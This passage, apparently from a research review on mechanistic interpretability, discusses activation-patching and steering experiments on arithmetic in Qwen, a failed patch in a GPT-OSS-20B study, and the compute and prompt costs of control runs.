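A further experiment tested residual stream directions in Qwen on calculations such as $(a \pm b) \times c$ and $(a \pm b) + c$. Intervening along a direction that clearly distinguished the inner addition from subtraction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. With 32 attempts, the 95% confidence interval still includes success rates up to 10.9%. For the multiplication form, the intervention hardly affected the output one way, so that half of the result is weaker. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed before the intervention, so it provides no evidence.

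The failed patch in Li and colleagues' GPT-OSS-20B experiment is also hard to interpret. A probe could tell with 88% accuracy whether the condition applied, and they conclude that this information is present in the model but doesn't affect its decision. But the patch replaced the last token's whole vector at layer 20 of 24, which is late enough that we would expect the output to move towards the donor's. Perhaps the last layers retrieved the original information again, or perhaps the donor and recipient runs hardly differed. Li and colleagues report the answer gaps for the recipients but not for the donors, so the second possibility remains open. A patch after the last layer would measure the available effect. They also note that patching several layers might succeed where one layer failed, which could happen if backup components compensate for a single patch.

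Each control donor requires at least one more patched run. Quirke's transfer tests took one to two hours per combination of model and family on an A100 data-centre graphics processor, and the whole study took 60 to 80 hours. Suitable prompts can be scarcer than computing time. Wang needed single-token words, prompts of equal length and a measurable conflict between the two meanings, which left 32 items in four models and 14 in the fifth. Requiring donors with the same target word would reduce these numbers further unless Wang wrote new items.
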